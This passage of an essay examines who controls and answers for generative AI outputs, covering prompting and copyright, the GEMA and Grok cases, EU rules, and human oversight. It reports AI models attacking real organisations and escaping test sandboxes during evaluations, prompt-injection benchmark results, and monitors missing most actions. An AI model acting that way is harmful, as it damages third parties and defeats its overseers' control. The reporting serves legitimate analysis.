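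Several commenters replied that human artists rely on chance too. Jackson Pollock could not say where each drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera doesn't decide when an animal walks past. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, layers and placement and physically carried out those choices, while the photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. It said the person's degree of control matters, not whether they can predict the result. Some image generators let users fix the "seed", the number that starts the process, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture every time. This lets the user predict the second picture without giving them any more control over it.

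### What the Office does accept

People can own the parts of a generated work that they visibly contributed. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses growing from it, gave the drawing to an AI system and asked for a photorealistic version. The outline of the mask, the position of its features and the arrangement of the stems survived in the output. The US Copyright Office registered those elements but not the realistic shading that the system had added. In another case, it refused to register a photograph that an AI system had repainted in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the original photograph was no longer clearly visible.

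The Office also counts creative selection and arrangement as authorship. For a comic book with pictures from Midjourney, it protected the author's text and the way she combined it with the pictures, but not the individual pictures. Editing by hand or with tools that regenerate a chosen part of an image can also count if the changes are creative enough. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that contained AI-generated material.

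In all of these cases, someone can show that a person put a particular feature in the work. The Office thinks a prompt doesn't establish this, because the system may ignore an instruction or carry it out in many different ways.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen has challenged this position in court. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney, won an art competition at a state fair in Colorado. He applied to register it in September 2022 and told the Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts. Midjourney generated four pictures for each. Allen picked one, asked for variations on it, chose one of those, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office would consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He refused, and sued in 2024.

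According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen argues that the U.S. Copyright Office applies a double standard because it grants photographers copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture, but expects AI users to control the expression precisely. In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office replies that Allen supplied ideas and approved a result. It found no sign that his first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney processed the last one, and it says that at each stage he could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again.

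The government also relied on Midjourney's documentation. One prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve quite different pitchers. Midjourney also warned users that if they asked for a party with "no cake", they would probably get a cake. Allen had refused to disclose his prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick. As a result, nobody could compare what he asked for with what he got.

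Allen's secrecy weakens his case because that comparison is the best evidence he could have offered. But the point about the first 623 prompts is also weaker than it looks, because they may have taught him what to write next even if they changed nothing inside Midjourney, just as a photographer can learn from test shots that don't change the camera.

Both sides had finished their written arguments and the case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit expects the first court decision to directly address how much human direction is enough. The ruling could be narrower, since the government asks the judge to defer to the Office's findings, and the judge could uphold the refusal simply because Allen would not disclaim the generated part.

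The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that in March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who had applied to register the copyright in an image that he said his AI system had created on its own. That left in place the rule that a work needs a human author, but the rule does not specify how much the human must do.

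### Courts and scholars who find direction enough

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion from the American officials, holding that a man who had made an image with Stable Diffusion was its author. He had used more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments, and the court found that the image reflected his personal expression. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. Allen entered about four times as many prompts and was still refused registration, so the number of prompts cannot explain the difference. The Beijing court treated the choices in the prompts as expression, whereas the Copyright Office treats them as ideas.

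Other countries' rules fall between these positions. Japan's 2024 guidelines list the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts and the selection among outputs as relevant factors, whereas the US Copyright Office gives no weight to repeated attempts. British law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, but no court has tested whether this covers generative AI.

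American law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Copyright Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. Edward Lee, another law professor, filed a brief supporting Allen.

Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, argues against this group. He says the prompt only starts a random process, and the same words can produce a completely different picture if the seed changes. He concludes that raw outputs should belong to everyone. His argument is strong against a prompt like his own example, "Seascape, Turner style", which leaves almost everything open, but weaker against a page-long description of every wave and boat, because several different pictures could all match it faithfully. Samuelson and her colleagues ask only that the output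 reflect the person's conception, which doesn't require the prompt to determine every detail.

### Do better models change the answer?

The Copyright Office limited its finding to the technology of the time and said it might reach a different conclusion if later tools gave users better control. That may happen sooner for some uses than for others. In Allen's case, the government excluded from its argument the image models released since early 2025, which let people edit a picture in plain English.

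The Office reasoned that systems ignore some instructions and fill in whatever the instructions leave out. A model that follows prompts more reliably weakens only the first point. All twelve of Midjourney's owl pitchers were green, ceramic and owl-shaped, as the prompt asked, but they differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A perfect score for following instructions would therefore be a poor measure of how much of a picture the user had decided.

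Editing in plain English is a more serious challenge to the view that prompts don't give users control. A user who can turn the cat grey without changing the rest of the picture no longer has to accept or reject the whole. After fifty such changes, the user may have decided most of what a viewer notices, much as they could with the region-editing tools the Office already accepts. But many systems now rewrite a user's prompt before generating anything. The Office warned that more automation of this kind might reduce users' control, because the system then works from instructions the user did not write.

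### Reasons that shape the work over time

Counting prompts, edits or steps may be the wrong approach. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that authorship depends on whether a person's judgments and reasons shape a work as it develops. Cao thinks that someone who decides the theme, the structure and the standard the result has to meet, but leaves nearly all the execution to the system, has a better claim to authorship than someone who enters hundreds of prompts and merely reacts to what the system offers.

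Cao starts from tracking and tracing, the two conditions for meaningful human control over weapons, and changes the tracking condition. A commander's reasons are supposed to be settled before the launch, but artists often discover what they want along the way. An unexpected picture may give them a better idea than the one they started with. Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions:

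- The person's reasons can form and change during the work, in response to what the system produces.
- The person evaluates those changes and accepts or rejects them, and doesn't just drift with the system's suggestions.
- The changes in their reasons make a real difference to how the work develops.
- The person can reject the system's default direction and start a new one that it did not offer.

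There must also be an identifiable person who understands the system's part in the work and can answer for the main choices.

One objection is that someone who likes a lucky result can easily claim afterwards to have intended it. Cao replies that a reason counts only if it changed the person's choices at the time. This is a good answer in principle, but it makes authorship hard to prove without drafts, rejected versions and a record of why the direction changed. Allen's 624 prompts might satisfy the first three conditions, or they might have been repeated tries at a lucky result, and only the history he kept secret could show which. Cao offers the account as a way for creators to examine their own work, not as a legal test or a way of measuring control.

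### Too little control to be an author, enough to be a wrongdoer?

If writing a prompt gives people too little control over a picture to own it, it may seem unfair to hold them responsible for the harm the picture does. Cao describes users as losing on both sides, and cites work by Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues on this "credit-blame asymmetry". Users readily get the blame for harmful outputs, because they usually decide to publish them, but find it harder to get full credit for good ones.

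An invented example shows why the two judgments can both be right. Suppose an image generator can produce 2^20 pictures, or about a million, all equally likely if the prompt is blank. Picking one takes 20 yes-or-no choices, or 20 bits. A user's prompt narrows the range to 2^14 pictures, about 16,000, which are again equally likely. By that measure, the user decided 6 of the 20 bits, less than a third of the picture, and the system decided the other 14.

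Now suppose that a protected cartoon character appears in 1.5% of the original million pictures but in 90% of the remaining 16,000. The prompt has made the character 60 times as likely, so the user has a great deal of control over whether the picture infringes, despite having little over the picture as a whole. A prompt for a beach at dusk in watercolour might also fix six bits but leave the chance of the character at 1.5%. Its writer would have just as much control over the picture as a whole but almost none over whether it infringes.

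The arithmetic also limits how much a vague prompt can raise the chance of a particular feature. Fixing six bits can make a feature at most 64 (2^6) times as likely. If the character had appeared in only 0.1% of the original pictures, a prompt would need to fix about ten bits to raise that to 90%. A prompt that turns a rare harm into a near certainty must therefore point towards it quite specifically. An expert could estimate the effect by running the system a few hundred times with and without the prompt.

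Authorship requires a person to be responsible for enough of a work's expression to deserve a right over it, while liability requires responsibility only for the harmful part. The users who asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs chose the feature that did the harm, though they decided little else about the resulting pictures.

Control over the harmful feature is not enough to establish blame, because the user may not have known what they were asking for. Someone who asks for a cheerful plumber from a video game may be describing a protected character without realising that anyone owns it. American copyright law can hold direct infringers liable even without that knowledge, and there the complaint about losing on both sides has some force. The complaint is much weaker where liability requires carelessness, or where the user saw the picture and published it anyway. Publishing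 is a separate act, which the user may fully control even if they had hardly any control over the picture.

People may not ordinarily separate authorship from responsibility. Cao reports a study by Paul Formosa and colleagues in which people who thought a writer had received more help gave that writer less credit as an author and held them less responsible. Those judgments were about the work as a whole, so they do not show how people would judge a writer who had specifically asked for the one harmful sentence.

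Conversely, a programmer who decides what to do but leaves most of the execution to an agent, as people did in Anthropic's study, could be the author of the resulting program by Cao's standard. But if the agent copied protected code while carrying out the plan, the programmer might have had no control over the copying.

### When a simple prompt produces protected lyrics

A German court has ruled on whether a user's prompt shifts responsibility away from the company that runs the model. GEMA, the German society that manages musicians' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, large parts of which ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word in answer to simple questions. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, OpenAI argued that any such text resulted from user prompts beyond its control.

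On 11 November 2025 the court rejected that argument and held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. OpenAI ran the models, had trained them on the lyrics, and was responsible for their design and for what they had memorised. The prompts were simple, while the models significantly influenced the outputs and generated their specific content.

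Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found two kinds of copying, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it delivered them to a user. GEMA won an injunction, a right to information and damages. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) adds that the court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. SUISA, GEMA's Swiss counterpart, noted later that month in *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) that the judgment was not final and would probably go to a higher court.

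The ruling is consistent with users having had control over the harmful feature. Someone who asks for the lyrics of a particular song chooses which protected work will appear, even without typing a line of it. OpenAI's choices in training made it possible for those lyrics to appear. Both the user and OpenAI had control over the infringement, and the court had to decide only whether the user's share excused OpenAI. American courts, which look for the person whose volitional conduct made the copy, might still decide on the same facts that the user was that person.

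The court's emphasis on simple prompts suggests that an elaborate one could lead to a different result. If a user spent an hour getting round OpenAI's filters to extract a lyric, the company could more plausibly say that the user was responsible. But length or effort alone would not be enough to shift responsibility. Someone who wrote a long prompt for a love song about trains might get somebody else's chorus by accident, and would have had less control over the copying than a person who asked for the lyrics in five words.

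### When the prompt only sets a goal

A prompt to an AI agent usually specifies a goal and leaves the means open, so harm may come from a step the user never considered. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a harm the prompt did not mention. The risk is about 1% over ten actions and about 9.5% over a hundred. The user has accepted a risk that grows with the length of the task, though they have not made any particular harm more likely by describing it.

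Some goals make harmful means the easiest ones. If a café owner tells an agent to get the café to the top of a review site by Friday, the agent is much more likely to post fake reviews, even though the owner didn't ask for them, because honest customers rarely write that many reviews in a few days. The instruction gives the owner real control over the harm, and it would be reasonable to hold them accountable if they could have foreseen it.

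Users can also try to rule out harmful means in the prompt, for example by telling the agent not to mention competitors. Whether the agent complies depends on how the model responds to the instruction. The Midjourney warning about the party with no cake is an extreme case from an older image model, where naming the unwanted thing made it more likely to appear. Language models generally handle such instructions better, but a sentence in a prompt can't remove an agent's access to an account. If the user forbids something and the agent does it anyway, the prompt is evidence that the user took some care and did not want the harm.

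### The café owner's prompt

The owner asked for a summer campaign. Under the Copyright Office's standard, that request is an idea, so the owner is not the author of the poster. The Beijing court would have no long series of choices by the owner to rely on. Cao would find that the owner's reasons stopped affecting the campaign once the agent began, because the owner never saw a draft.

The owner also had little control over either harmful feature. Asking for a summer campaign hardly made a protected character or a false claim about a rival's hygiene more likely than any other advertising request would have. The Munich court's reasoning would also favour placing responsibility not on the owner but on the laboratory, which chose the training data and designed the model, and perhaps on the marketing firm, which ran the agent.

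A few more words in the prompt could have changed this. Asking for "that cartoon duck everybody loves" would have made infringement likely. If the owner had asked for posters showing why nobody should eat at the café across the road, a false claim about hygiene would have been a foreseeable way of carrying out the request. In both cases the owner would still be far from an author, but could fairly be held accountable for the harm.

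One instruction in the actual prompt, to post the campaign online, had a large effect on the harm. Without it, the poster might have stayed in a drafts folder until somebody looked at it. The owner had complete control over whether to give that instruction, and is accountable for at least that decision. Whether that decision was careless depends on what the marketing firm had told the owner about the agent's mistakes and whether the owner could easily have asked to see the posters first.

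## Does configuring the system amount to control?

The café owner typed one request. By then the marketing firm had written the instructions that the agent reads before every job, connected it to the accounts it could post to, and decided that posts needed no approval. The laboratory had decided what the model learned. Both influenced what kinds of poster could appear, though neither chose this one.

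### What a firm or a laboratory fixes beforehand

A system prompt works much like a user's prompt. The software places it ahead of the user's message, and the model computes its probabilities from both. A line such as "never mention other businesses" therefore makes such mentions less likely but does not rule them out.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect doesn't depend on any text the model reads at the time. It is also harder to check than a system prompt, because nobody can look at the weights and see what the extra training changed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of a commercial model's safety training.

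The ordinary software around the model controls its tools and permissions. The model may generate a request to post on the café's page, but if the firm never connected the page, the program that handles requests can't carry it out. The software also enforces limits on time, spending or the number of actions. If each action again carries a 0.1% chance of harm, a cap of 20 actions keeps the total risk at about 2%.

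Filters give less certain control. A filter is a second program, often another model, that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as forbidden, so it misses some forbidden ones and blocks some harmless ones. Whoever hosts a system can also change or withdraw it later, unlike a laboratory that has published its weights for download.

### One output or the whole range

None of these settings lets the firm say what tomorrow's poster will look like, but they can rule out possibilities, and it takes surprisingly little to do so.

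In the earlier example, an image generator has 20 bits to settle and a protected cartoon character appears in 1.5% of its pictures. If the firm blocks exactly those pictures, 98.5% of the range remains, so the block settles only about 0.02 of the 20 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.985). The chance of the character appearing still falls to zero. The firm would have fully determined whether the character appears while deciding almost nothing else about the picture. By comparison, the prompt that raised the character's chance of appearing to 90% settled six bits.

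The example assumes a perfect filter, and real filters are much worse. But the weapons rules also remove possibilities by limiting the time, area and number of engagements.

### How firmly do instructions bind?

In *IH-Benchmark*, the security company HiddenLayer tested what models do when instructions conflict (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026). The company ran 2,323 scenarios five times on each of 32 model configurations. In 499 scenarios, the user asked for something the system prompt forbade. In the others, an email, web page or file that the model read during its task contained an instruction the user had not given.

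On average, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time when it conflicted with the user's instructions, and resisted the planted instructions 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction, while Qwen 3 235B resisted about one in twenty. The choice of model is therefore one of the most important a deployer makes.

Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Models followed a ban on disparaging others in 96.4% of conflicts, but a ban on using any tool in only 53.2%. Disconnecting an agent's tools is therefore far more reliable than telling it not to use them. Adding an instruction to the system prompt to ignore override attempts raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% when a user's direct request conflicted with the rule.

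These tests had a single user message each, and an agent's work usually runs much longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises several studies in which models departed from their instructions as conversations grew longer, in one study within eight rounds. A likely reason is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text from which the model computes its next token. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated long conversations with rules taken from real conversations. Accuracy fell by more than 40% when models had to follow several rules at once. Those rules came from users, not a system prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about configuration.

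The deployer can't fully fix this, because how much weight a system prompt carries depends on the developer's training. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on system prompts that conflicted with user requests. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, usually followed the user. Adjusting its internal activity raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. A developer could make that adjustment, but a firm renting access to a model normally could not. The experiment covered only four conflicts, about matters such as formatting and style.

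Instructing a system to "never do X" is useful, but it doesn't make X impossible. It would be careless for a deployer to treat the instruction as a guarantee, and the published failure rates make that harder to excuse.

### Changing a system can make it yours

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties partly by who configured what. An organisation is a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. Anyone who uses a system in their work is a deployer. Under these definitions, the marketing firm would be the provider of its agent and the café owner would be the deployer.

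Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, testing and documentation. Under Article 25, somebody else takes over those duties if they:

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modify such a system, and it remains high-risk;
- change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

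A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed. The original provider then has to give the new provider information to help it, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

Marketing is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the poster triggers none of this. But if the café owner used the same agent to rank applicants for summer jobs, the third rule could arguably make the owner a provider, even if the owner changed only the request. The legal consequences here follow from the choice of purpose, however much or little technical work it involved.

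Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system (Article 14 sets out what oversight the design must allow) and monitor its operation. They must also ensure that input data is relevant and keep logs for at least six months, but only to the extent that they control the data and the logs, so deployers with less control have lighter obligations.

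Most of these rules do not apply yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the money goes to the state, not to victims.

General-purpose models have their own rules. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies such a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the laboratory used 3 × 10^25 operations, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 on fine-tuning, which is far more than any marketing agency could manage. Even then, the firm's duties would cover only the modification.

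The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies obligations they could not meet, but it is a poor measure of control. A system prompt requires no training, and training on the ten examples Qi's group used required very little, yet either can change a model's behavior far more than a large but harmless round of extra training.

### The power to update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive ties liability to control more directly. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless.

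Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The directive removes that defence where the defect comes from something still within the "manufacturer's control", such as a software update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control if it carries out or authorises a change to the product, or if it can supply updates, even if it never does. An employer's right to give orders likewise counts as control even when the employer doesn't use it.

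Anyone other than the manufacturer who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as its manufacturer. This approach fits generative systems better than the compute threshold does, because a hosted model may change many times after a customer starts paying for it. A laboratory that updates its model can't claim that it had already parted with the product before the update.

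The directive would not help anyone harmed by the poster, though. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work, so it doesn't cover a café's lost trade or a studio's infringed copyright.

### Grok: when the instructions change

The chatbot Grok shows how much configuration can change a system's behaviour. In May 2025 it began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, said that somebody had altered its system prompt without authorisation. In July 2025 it praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that was live for about 16 hours and included new instructions, and said the update was separate from the underlying language model. If that is right, changes to the text and software around the model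 caused this behaviour without any change to its weights.

The larger case began in December 2025, when Grok's image generation and editing tools became available to all users. Within weeks, people were using them to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of these pictures that showed children at 23,000 or more.

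In early January 2026, X's safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of making abuse images in breach of its terms and of writing prompts to defeat its safeguards. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over output from the company's own system. A claim in London's High Court concerns whether the developer is responsible for what users make.

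Governments have looked mainly at the company's own choices. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

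On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, and related companies under consumer protection law. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia bases its case largely on configuration. Virginia alleges that the published system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and that the word "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. It also alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most other developers use and advertised a "spicy mode". The advertising recalls the evidence of intent in Grokster. Virginia says the abuse continued and became profitable when the company restricted image tools to paying users. The company replies that it tightened its protections promptly after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

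The users are accountable, as the company says, because each chose the photograph and the harm. But the company may be accountable too, because it had a different kind of control. It decided how easily millions of people could make such pictures, and it could change that for all of them at once. The company has a much better argument against its own accountability when a user spends hours defeating a safeguard than when a user types a short request and gets the image straight away.

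### Four break-ins during safety tests

The Grok lawsuits accuse a company of choosing weak settings, whereas the harm Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came from a setting that nobody had meant to choose. Anthropic had been testing the hacking ability of its Claude models with a contractor, Irregular, which built simulated networks for them to attack. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet.

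In four incidents, models attacked real organisations. One took data from a company that happened to share the fictional target's name. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. The models were being tested without their usual safeguards to measure what they could do.

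Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It said that many factors had contributed but that Anthropic was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic thereby accepted the work of putting things right, but did not settle who would owe the affected organisations compensation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available and that Irregular missed the clash of names.

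A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, state which targets are in scope, and run monitors that can stop a test. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A false claim can lead a model to treat real systems as part of a simulation, while an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

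The first account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Anthropic revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the software package run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

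Anthropic also described a training decision it now regards as a mistake. It trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the software package, and gave only one of them exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks a task. It released the version trained without the exercises, which its employees found more usable. Later experiments suggested that omitting them had probably made the model behave worse.

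Configuration choices by two organisations therefore led to the same harm. Irregular built the environment, while Anthropic trained the model, wrote the prompt and decided to run the test without safeguards. Neither knew about the open connection, but either could have found it by checking.

### Can anyone configure away what they did not foresee?

There is a good case that configuration is the best ground for accountability. The person who configures a system does so before any harm occurs, usually with time to think. The choices are few, deliberate and often written down, so a court can see them, while it can rarely see what happened inside a model. These choices also affect every later use, so whoever decided that an agent may publish without approval has a part in everything it publishes, while someone who prompts it once has a small part in one result.

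The reply is that nobody can guard against what they can't foresee. Anthropic wrote that it did not anticipate the incidents in its testing before release because it had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the exercise's scope. According to Irregular, the failures occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. A deployer with far less money and expertise would have had even less chance of finding them.

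But a kind of harm can be foreseeable even when the particular event is not. Nobody could have predicted which companies the models would attack, but it was entirely predictable that an AI system told to break into computers might reach real ones if somebody left it connected to the internet. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing such access was a matter of "basic control measures". A sealed environment would have protected even targets that nobody had thought of. The reason to restrict what a system can do grows stronger as its behavior becomes harder to predict.

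Even a careful boundary can fail in a way its builders could not have foreseen. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic tested one of its own filters on the transcripts and found that it would have blocked 66% of the actions in the software package case but only 7% of those by the model that eventually stopped, perhaps because that attack looked like an ordinary exercise. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Irregular argues that tests without internet access are less realistic, and an agent that cannot post anything is no use to a marketing firm.

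Control and knowledge can also belong to different parties. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung et al., 2025) argues that accountability has to rest with someone who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcomes. A deployer decides what the system may do but often knows little about how the model fails, while the developer knows more about the model and less about how it is used. It is hard to blame the deployer for not restricting a weakness that the developer knew about and didn't disclose, but the deployer can't claim to be surprised by one that the developer has published.

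The reply therefore works as an excuse only in the few cases where the field did not know about the kind of harm, or where the only person who knew did not pass it on. It doesn't excuse a firm that knew its system might do harm and had a cheap way to prevent it, but didn't use it for the sake of convenience.

### The firm's settings and the laboratory's

The marketing firm's settings addressed neither of the known risks, false claims and famous characters. A ban on disparaging other businesses would have been easy to add. Judging by HiddenLayer's figures, it would probably have worked, since nothing in the owner's request conflicted with it, though it might have weakened over a long night's work as web pages and tool results accumulated.

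A filter for famous characters would have helped with the picture but not with the hygiene claim. To guard against the hygiene claim, the firm could have limited the agent to factual statements supplied by the café, or held each post as a draft. The firm chose to let the agent publish unsupervised, presumably because customers like that, and this choice makes the firm the most clearly accountable of the three.

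The laboratory's choices came earlier and applied to everyone. It decided which pictures to train on, how strongly the model should follow a system prompt, and what to tell customers about the model's faults. It could not have known about the café or its rival. If it warned the firm that the model invents facts about businesses and that the firm should check them before publishing, most of the responsibility for the false claim stays with the firm. The laboratory bears more responsibility for the character, because it made the model able to generate it by training on it and, if it hosts the model, could have blocked it.

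Responsibility would shift toward the laboratory if it had updated the model the week before. Suppose the firm had tested its settings thoroughly on the old version, and the new version followed system prompts less closely. The same instructions would then constrain the model less. Unless the laboratory had warned its customers, or the firm could have stayed on the old version, the laboratory would have changed the effect of the firm's configuration without the firm's knowledge, and should be accountable for the difference.

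## Does overseeing a deployed system amount to control?

While the marketing firm's agent worked through the night, the only human safeguard was an employee with a dashboard and a stop button. Many companies and several laws rely on someone in that position to keep an AI system under control. That person's control depends on what they can see and how quickly they can act on it.

### Three ways to oversee a system

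Human oversight usually takes one of three forms.

- *Approval.* The system proposes an act and waits until a person agrees. Engineers call this a human "in the loop".
- *Live supervision.* The system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, which makes them a human "on the loop".
- *Later review.* A person examines logs or samples of the work after the system has finished.

An approver can prevent any act, but can usually only accept or refuse what the system offers. A supervisor can stop harm in progress, although some acts take effect before anyone can react. A reviewer can't change the acts under review, but can influence what the system does next and how the organisation repairs the damage.

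To use any of these powers, a person needs five things:

- information about what the system is doing or is about to do;
- enough understanding to recognise a harmful act;
- time to examine the act before it takes effect;
- authority to refuse or stop it;
- a means of stopping it that works.

Human oversight can be useless if the reviewer lacks the power to stop the system. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes review steps where the software can carry out an act even after the reviewer records a rejection. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language model applications and found that they tend to call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the system.

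### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to writing these needs into law. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

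- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Under a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. European or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26 requires deployers to ensure their overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

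Article 14 lists information, understanding, authority and a means of stopping the system, but not time to act. A provider might therefore claim that a stop button is enough to comply, even if the system acts too fast for anyone to use it. A regulator could reply that such oversight isn't effective.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers have recognised their own automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the EU AI Act focuses on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn a hospital's staff about over-reliance, but the hospital decides whether each of them has to check 20 cases a day or 400.

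None of this binds anyone yet, because the delay to the high-risk rules also covers Article 14. The article first applies on 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

### How well do people oversee machines?

In a 1999 experiment on automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those students missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

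In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He thinks these policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan before a democratic body approved or rejected it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* recommends this approach for AI more generally.

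A small business can't hold a democratic review of its marketing software, but it can still be asked for evidence that its oversight works. A firm that advertises human oversight as a safeguard could test it, for instance by slipping a few false posters into the queue and counting how many its staff catch.

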